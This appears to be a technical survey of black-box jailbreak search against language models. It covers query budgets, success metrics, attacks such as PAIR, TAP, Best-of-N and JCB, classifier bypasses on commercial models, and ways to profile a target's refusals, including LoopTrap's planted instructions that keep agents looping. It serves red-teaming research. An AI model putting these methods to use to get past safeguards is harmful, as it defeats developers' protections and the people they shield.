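# Black-box jailbreak search: wasted queries and whether profiling the target model's refusals reduces them

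## Jailbreak search through an interface, and why queries are limited

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. In black-box jailbreak search, a tester uses an automated method to find such prompts by sending text to the model and reading the replies, without access to its weights, gradients or internal states. Developers search their own models this way, and academic groups and outside evaluators search models they didn't build. Each prompt takes time and money, and a tester who sends a long run of harmful-looking prompts to a commercial service can lose the account. The number of prompts a search needs therefore matters, as well as whether it succeeds.

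### Refusals and jailbreaks

Training on large amounts of text does not by itself reliably teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so developers add refusal training afterwards. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, describes one common form, in which the developer continues training the model on curated safety data that includes examples of refusals. Developers have to limit this training because too much of it causes over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests too.

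Most deployed models have further layers. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (training guided by people's judgements of replies), system prompts (standing instructions that guide the model while it runs) and guardrails that block undesired outputs. From outside, a refusal can look much the same whichever layer produced it, so testers usually treat the model and its safeguards as one target model.

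In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, distinguishes this from indirect prompt injection, where the user is honest and the hostile text is in a web page or email that the model processes. The two need different defences, and this section covers only jailbreaks.

People are good at finding jailbreaks. In an online competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), more than 500 participants produced successful attacks in every scenario the organisers set. But skilled people are expensive and their searches are hard to repeat the same way, which is why automation is useful. Replaying a fixed list of old jailbreaks costs less, but it mostly tests whether the developer has dealt with that list. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences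 with methods tuned to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer who had relied on the original numbers would have shipped a safeguard that barely worked. Automated search also gives outsiders some idea of what an attacker with no special skill could manage, since anyone can run the code.

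### The search loop

Most automated methods run the same loop. The search proposes a candidate prompt for a given harmful request and sends it to the target (one query, or target call). A judge then decides whether the reply fulfils the request. If it doesn't, the search revises its candidates and tries again, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. The judge may be a classifier, another language model or a person, and judges disagree often enough to affect the results.

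Three older methods recur throughout the literature. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, PAIR, in which a second language model, the attacker model, writes the prompts. Before each new attempt, the attacker model reads its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's scores. PAIR's standard setting runs 30 of these conversations, each at most three steps long, so one request can use up to 90 queries.

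TAP, from Mehrotra and colleagues, turns PAIR's single chain into a tree. Each round, the attacker model writes several variants, an evaluator model removes the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the next round starts from the best-scoring variants that remain.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't use the model's replies to revise a request. It makes small random changes to the request's text until one version gets through or it has tried 10,000 versions.

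The methods differ in how many queries they send to the target. When Mehrotra and colleagues switched off TAP's pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the number of queries to the target nearly doubled. Pruning uses calls to the evaluator, which the tester controls, to reduce calls to the target, which the tester does not control. Chao and colleagues ran GCG, a gradient-based attack that needs access to the model's weights, as a comparison, and it used about 256,000 queries per request.

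### Counting success and cost

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which the judge accepts some reply. On its own it hides how many attempts the search had. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, a comparison of eleven attacks under equal query budgets, fix this with two measures. Take n harmful requests and allow at most B queries for each. Let s_i(B) equal 1 if any of the first B replies to request i succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Let c_i(B) be the number of the query that first succeeds, or B if none does. Then:

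ASR@B = (1/n) Σ s_i(B)

Average target calls (ATC) = (1/n) Σ c_i(B)

He et al. count every call to the target model, including those that return a refusal or a blocked reply and those that a method makes to warm up before its first attempt. Ten replies returned in one batch count as ten calls. They record calls to the attacker model separately because those draw on a different resource.

Counting each failed request as the full budget B can reverse which target model appears to take fewer queries to jailbreak. Chao and colleagues reported queries per success, which averages over successful requests only. By that measure, PAIR needed fewer queries against Claude Instant 1.2 (13.7) than against GPT-4 (23.7), but it succeeded on 3% of requests against Claude Instant 1.2 and 48% against GPT-4. If every failure counts as the 90 queries it was allowed, the averages become roughly 88 for Claude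 Instant 1.2 and 58 for GPT-4.

How should success grow with the budget? The simplest model treats each query as an independent try with the same chance p of success. All B tries fail with probability (1 − p)^B, so

chance of at least one success in B tries = 1 − (1 − p)^B

and with no limit on the budget the expected wait for the first success is 1/p queries. Suppose p is 2%. The expected wait is 50 queries, yet a budget of 50 succeeds only about 64% of the time, and getting to 95% takes 149. Capped at 50, the search uses about 32 queries on average, because many runs end early. Now double p to 4%. The expected wait halves to 25, and the same budget of 50 succeeds about 87% of the time. Any knowledge of the target that is worth having must show up in roughly this way, as a higher chance per query.

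Treating queries as independent tries is reasonable for Best-of-N, but less so for PAIR or TAP, where each attempt builds on the last. Independent tries also need some source of randomness. Hughes and colleagues sent unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, and success barely improved. With sampling on, a prompt that had already worked once produced a harmful reply again only about 20% of the time, so a refusal is better thought of as a probability than as a fixed rule.

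The weaker assumption is that p is the same for every request. If half the requests have a 4% chance of success per query and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but ASR@50 is about 43%, not the 64% that the formula gives for the average. When requests differ in difficulty, putting an average p into the formula always overstates what a larger budget will achieve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. The share of requests not yet jailbroken after N tries then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. In one of the paper's simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the average chance per query is 9%. The one-p formula would predict success on 99%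 of requests after 50 tries, while the Beta model predicts about 66%.

Using Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 samples each and 78% with 10,000. A hundred times the budget did not quite double the success rate, because the easy requests succeeded early and the hard ones used the rest of the budget. The shape of the curve relating success to budget is still disputed. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, which Feng and colleagues recover from their model at large numbers of samples (N), while *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the data do not follow a clean one. For comparing methods, this dispute matters less than the fact that curves can cross, which makes a success rate of little use without its budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random text changes did worse than a trained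 attacker model on the first try and better by the fifteenth.

### Why queries are scarce

Price is the easiest constraint to calculate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). A query with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore costs 4.4 cents. A test of 200 harmful requests at 100 queries each would cost $880 if every request used its whole budget, not counting any attacker model or judge. At Best-of-N's 10,000 queries per request, the same test would cost $88,000.

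Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation, as of late November 2026, lists monthly spending caps of $500 on the lowest standard tier, $1,000 on the second and $200,000 on the third. On the lowest tier, the $880 test would stall until the following month unless Anthropic raised the limit. New organisations may start below all three tiers. Speed is less of a problem. The lowest standard tier allows the Fable 5.x models 100,000 output tokens a minute, or about 100 replies of the assumed length, so 20,000 queries would take a little over three hours. These limits are manageable for an established, well-funded tester at 100 queries per request, but at 10,000 the lowest standard tier would need two weeks of continuous running even without the spending cap.

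Detection is harder to plan for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and also prohibits spreading the activity over several accounts to avoid notice. Suspected violators face a warning, throttling, suspension or termination. The company monitors for violations with classifiers, which *Building safeguards for Claude* describes as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of misuse in real time.

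OpenAI may warn users who try to bypass its safeguards, and it can permanently close their accounts if violations continue. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits attempts to circumvent safety protections. Under its *Additional usage policies* for Gemini models, Google uses automated scanning backed by human review and keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days. Penalties range from temporary usage limits to account closure. Anthropic advises companies that build on Claude to consider throttling or banning users who repeatedly try to bypass their guardrails, so a tester who reaches the model through another company's product may be monitored by that company too.

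It is hard to say how tightly these policies limit testers in practice. None of them sets a number of attempts at which the company acts, so an unauthorised tester cannot plan around a known limit. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but the figure covers bans for every cause and doesn't show how many refused prompts lead to one. Permission removes much of the threat to an authorised tester's account, but the bill and the rate limits remain. A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has no provider to answer to, and a query uses only computing time.

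There is also a principled objection to counting queries. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence holds, and by their standard a defence that fails after a day on rented hardware does not. He and colleagues want to know which attack makes better use of limited access. Both are sensible things to measure, but ASR@20 measures only the second. A low score shows that the method has difficulty breaking the target within 20 queries, but doesn't show whether it would succeed with 2,000.

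### Degrees of knowledge about the target

If queries are scarce, a search should waste as few as possible on prompts that its particular target is bound to refuse. How well it can do this depends on what information it has, and methods fall into four groups on that basis.

Some search methods use no knowledge of the target, such as those that send a fixed set of templates to every model in the same order. garak, a public testing tool, includes a full version of TAP and a version that replays prompts stored from earlier TAP runs. The replay version is on by default because the full version needs two extra models. Best-of-N also chooses its prompts without using the target's replies. It sends each reply to a judge, but only to decide when to stop.

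For each harmful request, PAIR and TAP give the target's answers to an attacker model, which adjusts its next prompt. The search for the next request starts again from the same instructions, without any of the information about the target gathered earlier.

Other methods keep memory across requests. He and colleagues include AutoDAN-Turbo, which retrieves attack strategies based on the target's responses after a set of warm-up rounds. They also point to a newer system by Wen and colleagues that carries reusable attack skills from one request to the next. A library built from attacks on the current target contains knowledge of that target, while one imported from other models contains general knowledge of jailbreaks and is the same for every new target.

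The remaining option is to profile the target before the first request. The tester sends a few probes, which are queries meant to reveal how the target behaves rather than to obtain harmful content, and summarises the responses in a refusal profile that determines where the search starts. Under He and colleagues' counting rules, each probe counts as a target call. Using 40 probes therefore adds 40 queries for a tester with a single request, but only 0.2 queries per request when spread over 200 requests.

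A search is target-agnostic if it starts with the same candidates and preferences for every target, even if it then uses the target's replies. PAIR is target-agnostic in this sense. It uses the replies to revise its prompts, but its standard setting limits how much they can help. Each of the 30 conversations opens with a prompt written before the target has answered anything in that conversation, and allows at most two revisions. When a request uses all 90 queries, a third of them are opening guesses that don't depend on which model is the target.

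## How search without knowledge of the target wastes queries

A query is wasted if it neither succeeds nor helps the search choose a better prompt next. A search that starts without knowledge of its target sends many such queries. It tries kinds of attack that the target nearly always refuses. It gets back refusals too similar to show which prompt came closest, and it edits words that had no bearing on the refusal. It then gathers the same information about the target again for each new harmful request.

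### Attacks that suit a different target

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, ran several attacks on six open-weight models with 25 queries per request. GPTFuzz, which edits stock jailbreak templates, succeeded on 74% of requests against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 3% against Meta's LLaMA3-8B. PAIR succeeded on 67.5% and 29.5%, respectively. Both attacks did worse on LLaMA3-8B, and their ranking reversed. A tester who picked GPTFuzz because it did better on Qwen2.5-7B would have wasted almost the whole query budget on LLaMA3-8B.

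Older results show a bigger reversal in which attack works better. *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) reproduces success rates from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. Against Llama 2 7B, the gradient-based GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests and TAP on 9.3%. Against R2D2, which its developers had trained to withstand GCG, GCG succeeded on 5.5% and TAP on 60.8%.

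Without knowledge of the target, a search can waste most of its queries on attacks that never work. An attack family is a group of prompts that disguise a request in the same general way. Suppose a search divides 50 queries equally among five families, and prompts from one family succeed 10% of the time while prompts from the other four never succeed. The search uses only ten queries on the family that works, which gives it about a 65% chance of at least one success. Using all 50 queries on that family would raise the chance to 99.5%.

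Now suppose the five families have chances of 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. The average is still 2%, but using only the best family raises success from about 64% to only 78%. So the waste depends on how much the target's refusal rate varies between families, and that variation can be small whether the target is weak or strong overall. The comparisons above are only a rough guide to this variation because they compare whole methods, which differ in much more than prompt family.

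### Refusals that look alike

PAIR and TAP use a judge's scores to decide which failed prompts to build on, which only works if failed prompts get different scores. Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, tracked the scores as TAP revised its prompts. On a scale from 1 (completely harmless) to 10 (a successful jailbreak), the scores mostly stayed flat and then jumped from 1 to 10 in a single step. When every variant scores 1, TAP has no basis for choosing which ones to keep, so it is mostly guessing.

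The evidence for this is fairly weak. The plot covers two requests, and the judge that Zhao and colleagues designed for their own method gives a 1 to any reply containing any kind of refusal. If they also used that judge here, its rubric produced part of the jump, because a reply that gave half an answer and then declined would score the same as an outright refusal.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) still ran into this problem in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, where they trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a judge scored the target's reply highly. The target refused nearly all the attacker's early prompts, and these earned a reward of zero, so the training could not favour the better ones. They chose requests on which an attacker model without this training had never succeeded in thousands of tries. Training directly against the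 target produced no successes in 11 of 12 combinations of request and target.

After training first against weakened copies of the target, each refusing a little more than the last, the attacker model found successes in all 12, although in a few cases on 1% of its prompts or fewer. Making such copies requires the target's weights, which a black-box tester doesn't have. But the comparison suggests that flat feedback, rather than a lack of working prompts, was a large part of the difficulty.

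In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) attacked the classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. Their signal was even less informative, because they learned from each query only whether the classifier had flagged it. On a hard request the classifier flags every small variation of a prompt, so no variation looks like an improvement. To find improvements, they tested variations on easier inputs, chosen so that some of their current candidates got past the classifier and others did not.

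The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 against OpenAI's, which cost only $330 and $210 respectively. The resulting attacks also worked on requests that weren't used in the search. But Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that repeated flags would have got an ordinary account closed.

Success rates alone are a poor guide to which prompt is better. Distinguishing a prompt that succeeds 4% of the time from one that succeeds 2% of the time takes about 1,100 tries of each, and by then the worse prompt would have succeeded more than 20 times. This estimate uses the usual statistical standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

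One remedy is to grade failures more finely. *Diagnose Before You Refine* describes a method that uses a judge to give each reply a continuous score, based on whether it engages with the request and contains specific, usable content. The judge also scores two further dimensions, and the attacker model receives these diagnostic scores before revising the prompt. This should help when one failed reply is evasive and another is half an answer, but it can't help when two refusals are identical word for word, which is common with well-trained models.

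The scores in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) depend on the content of the target's replies. Chen and colleagues instead rank failed prompts with a second model they run themselves, so two prompts that drew identical refusals can still get different scores. But each prompt has already used a query by the time it is ranked.

### Edits in the wrong place

Many searches revise a prompt by changing words more or less at random. Chen and colleagues argue that a few words usually account for most of a refusal, so most random changes miss those words. Suppose 5 words in a 100-word prompt matter and each revision changes 3 at random. About 86% of revisions will leave all 5 untouched. With the target at temperature 0, as in their experiments, many of those revisions will get the same refusal.

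Their own method uses another model to estimate which words matter and concentrates its edits on them. They compared it with a version that chose where to edit at random. On three target models, the random version's success rate rose more slowly as the budget grew from 10 to 25 queries. This is reasonable evidence that where the edits are made matters.

The claim that only a few words trigger the refusal has weaker support. Chen and colleagues infer it from attention weights, which show how heavily one component of the second model draws on each word. They don't confirm it by deleting words and querying the target again.

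Gohil's method replaces about half of the words around a harmful request with synonyms and leaves the request itself unchanged. It succeeded on 61% of HarmBench requests on average across 21 models. The surrounding text evidently affects refusals too, so a search that edited only the obviously sensitive words could miss useful changes.

### Starting again with each request

Unlike PAIR and TAP, Gohil's method, JCB, carries what it learns about the target from one request to the next. It begins with 20 seed prompts, which a language model writes once and JCB reuses for every target. Each seed starts with a weight of 1. At every step, JCB picks an unsolved request at random, picks a seed with probability proportional to its weight, swaps in some synonyms and sends one query. If the judge's score passes a threshold, JCB adds 1 to the seed's weight and removes the request from the unsolved list.

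JCB uses these weights for every request. Each seed starts with a 5% chance of selection. If one seed has succeeded ten times and the others have always failed, its weight is 11 out of a total of 30, so JCB picks it 37% of the time.

Across five Llama models, JCB needed an average of 3.4 queries per successful request, compared with 59.2 for TAP and 63.6 for PAIR. The claim that JCB uses up to 94% fewer queries comes from this comparison. But the averages leave out failed requests, and Gohil took the TAP and PAIR figures from an earlier paper.

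Leaving out failures makes a large difference. Against Llama 2 7B, JCB averaged 4.7 queries on the requests where it succeeded, but it succeeded on only 148 of the 400 requests (37%). If it used all 4,000 queries it was allowed, it made about 27 for each success. Counting failures would probably raise PAIR's average by more, since PAIR failed more often on that model. JCB very likely needs fewer queries per success than PAIR, but the 94% figure isn't a reliable measure of the difference.

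Not all of the saving comes from reuse. JCB also differs from PAIR in its seeds and in how it edits prompts. When Gohil had a different model write the seeds, success against GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 77% to 35%. In his ablation, the seeds, the selection rule and the edits each helped.

Reuse also depends on earlier successes. JCB raises a seed's weight when it succeeds but never lowers it when it fails, so the weights barely change against a target that refuses almost everything. On Llama 2 70B, JCB succeeded on 12.7% of requests, slightly fewer than PAIR's 14.5%.

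An experiment by Burzyński and colleagues suggests that easier requests can help an attacker model learn to handle harder ones. They trained one attacker model on eight requests together instead of one hard request at a time. Direct training against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had mostly failed on single hard requests, but with this change it succeeded on 56% of 39 requests that the attacker model hadn't trained on. The two sets of requests differed in difficulty, so the comparison isn't exact. They suggest that the easier requests supply early successes, and that what the attacker model learns from them carries over to the harder ones. Against Google's gemma-4-31b-it, the same approach had a success rate of only 7%.

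### How much information a reply carries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to measure how much a search can learn from each reply. They use mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Z is what the attacker observes and T is what the attacker wants to know, then

I(Z;T) = Σ p(z,t) log2 [ p(z,t) / (p(z) p(t)) ]

where the sum runs over all values of Z and T, and the result is in bits. Suppose T is a fair coin flip. A reply that always reveals the result carries 1 bit. A reply that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and a reply unrelated to the coin carries none.

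Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Besides jailbreaks, they tried to extract hidden system prompts and recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They varied what the attacker could see and counted the queries needed to succeed, stopping each attack at 2,000. An attacker who saw only the text of the answer needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, reduced this to about a hundred. With the model's full reasoning visible, the attacker needed a few dozen.

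They then plotted the number of queries against the information per query on logarithmic scales. If halving the information per query doubles the number of queries, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, which revise their prompts based on the replies, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For non-adaptive attacks, which kept paraphrasing the original prompt, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

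The paper reports that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, although its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This discrepancy matters little because each p-value in the table is the smallest of three. With 21 tests in all, chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05.

The flat slopes for non-adaptive attacks are partly a consequence of the design. Paraphrasing doesn't use logits, so revealing them increases the measured information without changing the number of queries. Still, the contrast is useful for designing a search, since it illustrates that extra information in the replies saves queries only if the search uses it.

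### Why the lower bound fails

Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a theorem. For any tolerated chance of failure ε, they state that every strategy needs at least

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

queries, whether T has two possible values or many. A simple case contradicts this. Let T be a fair coin flip and let each reply reveal it without error, so that I is 1 bit. One query settles the matter completely. Yet for ε = 0.01 the formula requires log2(100), or 6.6 queries, and the requirement grows without limit as ε shrinks.

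The proof begins soundly, with Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how accurate a guess can be given the information behind it. For a yes-or-no T it gives

N·I ≥ H(T) − h(ε)

Here H(T) is the initial uncertainty about T, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The other term, h(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε), is the uncertainty that remains if the final guess is wrong with probability ε. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.08 bits, so N must be at least 0.92, which rounds up to the correct answer of one query.

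The last step of the proof is wrong. The remaining uncertainty is less than log2(1/ε), but that doesn't imply that N·I is at least log2(1/ε). The remaining uncertainty is subtracted from H(T), so replacing it with the larger log2(1/ε) gives N·I ≥ H(T) − log2(1/ε). In the coin example, this lower bound is 1 − 6.6 = −5.6, which rules nothing out because N·I can't be negative.

The formula can hold when T has many possible values. If they are all equally likely, it holds at ε = 0.01 once there are about 211 of them, and a hidden system prompt has far more. The true minimum then depends mainly on the number of possible values, and the formula gives a looser bound on it. For a jailbreak, T has only two possible values, success and failure, so this condition isn't met.

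Noisy replies don't justify the formula either, although they do show where a logarithm might come from. If each reply is independently right 90% of the time, a majority vote over five replies is wrong 0.9% of the time, while the formula requires more than 12 queries for an error of 1%. Bringing the error down to 0.01% takes 13 queries, so accuracy improves quickly with repetition. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) derives a minimum cost that rises with the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong answer, with a multiplier that depends on whether the queries are adaptive. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) gives bounds that also account for the number of hypotheses.

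The jailbreak experiments also differ from the theorem in how they define T. The theorem treats T as a single fixed fact that every reply helps to reveal, whereas in the experiments T is a label that a safety classifier assigns to each reply. The text of a reply determines its label, so logits and reasoning can't add information about that label. Kaneko and Baldwin nevertheless measured an increase of about half a bit per query. The increase presumably came from their estimator, a trained network that may extract information from some signals better than others, or from attacks succeeding more often when the attacker could see more.

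The second possibility would produce an inverse relation even without the theorem. If 1% of queries succeed, the success label carries 0.08 bits and the average wait is 100 queries. If 10% succeed, it carries 0.47 bits and the average wait is 10. The slope between those two points is about −1.3, so this possibility can't fully explain slopes so close to −1, but it makes them weak evidence for the bound.

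The query counts don't depend on the theorem, and they support the more modest conclusion that adaptive attacks with more information needed far fewer queries. They aren't a clean measure of black-box search, though, because one of the two adaptive methods was GCG, which in its usual form needs the target's weights.

### Learning about a target and getting past it

The theorem is about inferring a hidden property, where an attacker fails by guessing wrong, whereas a jailbreak search fails by running out of queries before any prompt works. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, reducing the chance of failure to ε takes about ln(1/ε)/p queries, or about 230 when p is 2% and ε is 1%. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that an attacker with almost no information needs about 1/ε queries and that leaked information reduces this to log(1/ε). With independent tries, the number of queries already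 grows with log(1/ε), even though the search learns nothing from its failures. Better information can instead reduce the number of queries by raising p.

If exactly one of 1,000 candidate prompts works, ten yes-or-no questions could identify it, provided each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. But the target responds to only one prompt at a time, so a tester who tries them in random order needs about 500 queries on average, and the first refusal provides only 0.0014 bits of information about which prompt works. A tester might also succeed on the first query by luck and learn almost nothing about how the target treats other requests, or know exactly which family of prompts the target is weak against and still fail to write one that works.

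Probing aims to learn about many prompts from each query. If 1,000 candidate prompts fall into ten equal families and a few probes identify the right family, the average search drops from about 500 queries to about 50, plus the probes. This only works if the target responds similarly to prompts in the same family and if probing uses fewer queries than it saves.

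## The case for profiling the target before the search

Researchers who favour profiling the target before the search object to attacks that aren't tailored to it. In *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, Liu and Lin (2025) criticise existing methods for treating every model as the same generic function and using the same templates on all of them. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They argue that an attacker should learn an agent's tendencies first and then design each attack around them. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers should infer a system's defences instead of searching blindly for a prompt that gets past them.

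The case for profiling depends on four conditions. Targets must differ in which attack family works best on them, not just in how easily they yield overall. Each target's pattern must hold from one request to the next. A few probes must be enough to reveal that pattern. The tester must also know which attack family suits each pattern. If the same family works best on every target, the tester can start with it and skip the probes, however accurate they are.

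### From probes to starting preferences

After the target answers the probes, the tester scores the replies, and a rule converts the scores into a starting preference for each attack family.

LoopTrap has the most explicit conversion rule. Its attacks don't seek harmful content. They plant text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent keeps working after it has finished its task and runs up costs. Xu and colleagues score four weaknesses, each a tendency that can stop an agent from finishing. For each weakness they run the agent twice on a trivial question, once normally and once with a planted instruction. If the agent takes T_clean steps normally and T_planted steps with the instruction, its score for weakness d is

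s(d) = min( T_planted / (5 × T_clean), 1 )

An agent that takes 2 steps normally and 8 with the instruction scores 0.8. An agent that ignores the instruction still scores 0.2, because its two step counts are equal. The starting preference for attack strategy k is then the average score over the set D_k of weaknesses that the strategy exploits:

π(k) = (1/|D_k|) Σ s(d), summed over d in D_k

Finding out which strategies exploit which weaknesses takes far more work than the probes. Before building LoopTrap, Xu and colleagues ran ten strategies on 60 tasks, five times each, against eight agents, for a total of 24,000 runs. Liu and Lin tested GPT-4 under 11 persona instructions to measure how well each manipulation strategy works on each personality type, then used the results to attack other models. In both cases, profiling a new target takes few queries only if the earlier measurements apply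 to it.

The search can treat the preferences as an order to follow or as a hint. LoopTrap does the latter. It picks the strategy with the highest value of

average result of k + 1.5 √(ln N / n_k) + 0.3 π(k)

where N is the number of attack episodes so far and n_k is the number that used strategy k. The middle term favours strategies that the search has rarely tried. The average result is the factor by which the strategy lengthened the agent's runs, usually between 1 and 4. Since π(k) can't exceed 1, the profile adds at most 0.3, so it can influence which strategy goes first but a few episodes' results soon outweigh it.

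LoopTrap saves the profile from its eight probing runs and reuses it for every later attack on the same agent. The profile goes out of date if the provider changes the model or its filters.

### When a profile is worth its queries

Take eight attack families and a budget of 20 queries per request. The right family succeeds on 30% of queries and each of the others on 2%. A search that picks a family at random for every query has an average chance of 5.5% per query, so its chance of at least one success is

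1 − (1 − 0.055)^20 = 67.7%

Suppose the tester spends 8 queries on probes and the other 12 on whichever family the profile names. If the profile is right, the search succeeds 98.6% of the time (1 − 0.7^12). If the profile is wrong, it succeeds 21.5% of the time (1 − 0.98^12). With a profile that is right 80% of the time, the overall success rate is

0.8 × 98.6% + 0.2 × 21.5% = 83.2%

Profiling matches random choice when the profile is right 60% of the time. If the tester spreads the probes over many requests, almost all 20 queries go to the search, and the break-even accuracy falls to 52%.

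A break-even accuracy of 52% is still high, since a blind guess among eight families is right only 12.5% of the time. It is high because a tester who uses only the family named by the profile gives up the variety that makes random choice work fairly well. Suppose the tester has already run the probes, and gives half of the 20 queries to the named family and spreads the other half at random over the remaining seven. The break-even accuracy then drops to 28%. The split also does better when the profile is 80% accurate, succeeding on 89.4% of requests, compared with 86.6% for a tester who uses only the named family.

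Random choice is also a slightly weak baseline. A search that takes the families in turn tries the right one two or three times in 20 queries and succeeds 70.8% of the time, also without knowledge of the target. To match that search, a profile built for a single request needs to be right 64% of the time.

The tester can't reach that accuracy by trying each family once. The right family fails 70% of the time, so after eight trials the tester identifies it only about 36% of the time, even when guessing at random if nothing succeeds. Trying each family five times, which takes 40 queries, raises this to about 73%. To be useful, short probes therefore have to reveal the target's pattern more reliably than a single attack does. This is why Xu and colleagues, and Liu and Lin, measure other behaviour and infer the best attack from it.

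The benefit also depends on how uneven the target's weaknesses are. Suppose the average chance is still 5.5%, but the right family succeeds on 8% of queries and the others on 5.14%. With one request, even a profile that is always right now does worse than random choice, because the 12 queries left after probing succeed 63.2% of the time, against 67.7% for random choice. Sharing the eight probes between two requests leaves 16 queries for each and raises success to 73.7%. With many requests, it approaches 81.1%. For a tester with a single request, probing is therefore worthwhile only if the families differ a lot, while a tester with hundreds can benefit from small differences.

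Small budgets make probing harder to justify. The method in *Diagnose Before You Refine* switches strategy during the search and averages 89.8% success within 10 target queries. For a single request, eight probes would use most of that budget. In the uneven example with a budget of 10, a profile that is right 80% of the time gives 41.6% success, compared with 43.2% for random choice.

These figures are based on the assumption that the same family is best for every request, but Xu and colleagues found that a strategy's effect also depends on the task. One of their strategies lengthened runs by a factor of 3.6 on technology tasks and 1.7 on mathematics tasks. A single profile per target misses such differences, so a search that relies on it will start some requests with the wrong family even when the profile is right on average.

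### What a profile can hold

The simplest profile is the target's name. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) had attacker models rewrite harmful requests with and without being given the target's name. A name contains no measurements, so it helps only if the attacker model learned something about the target from its training data.

That knowledge is patchy. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues asked models to identify which model family had written a piece of text. They were right 34% of the time when the model that wrote it was released before their training cutoff, and 15% when it was released later. Knowing a model's name also doesn't reveal the system prompt and filters that a company may have added. The name is at least easy to obtain. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model's version from its answers to eight probes.

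LoopTrap's profile consists of four numbers, each measured by running a small version of the attack. The profile is therefore fairly direct evidence of how an agent will respond to the full attack. An agent that takes many extra steps on a trivial question because of a planted instruction will plausibly do the same on a real task.

Liu and Lin profile the target model using the Big Five, the traits that psychologists commonly use to summarise human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The target answers harmless, open-ended questions about how it would handle various situations, and a judge model rates the answers from 1 to 5 on each trait. The method averages the ratings for each trait, picks the trait furthest from the neutral value of 3, and looks up in the GPT-4 table which manipulation strategy worked best on that trait. An attacker model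 then plans and conducts a multi-turn conversation based on that strategy.

This rule uses only the trait furthest from neutral, so it discards most of what the probes measured. For example, a model that scores 4.5 on agreeableness and 2 on conscientiousness gets the treatment for high agreeableness. The trait furthest from neutral may not be the one that most affects refusals. The questions are also harmless, so the target has nothing to refuse and the profile contains no direct evidence about its safeguards.

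Yang and colleagues profile the safeguards directly, in systems that generate images. Their method, MIND, keeps a running estimate of whether the system relies more on checking text or on checking images, how strict it is, and how likely its images are to drift from the request. It also keeps a sensitivity score between 0 and 1 for each concept that might trigger a block. When the system refuses a prompt or returns a toned-down image, a language model guesses which concept was responsible, and MIND raises that concept's score G:

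new G = G + 0.3 × (1 − G) × (confidence in the guess)

With full confidence, a score of 0 rises to 0.30 after one failure and 0.51 after two. Yang and colleagues call this an approximate Bayesian update, but their rule only raises the score. A true Bayesian update would also lower it when a prompt containing the concept succeeded.

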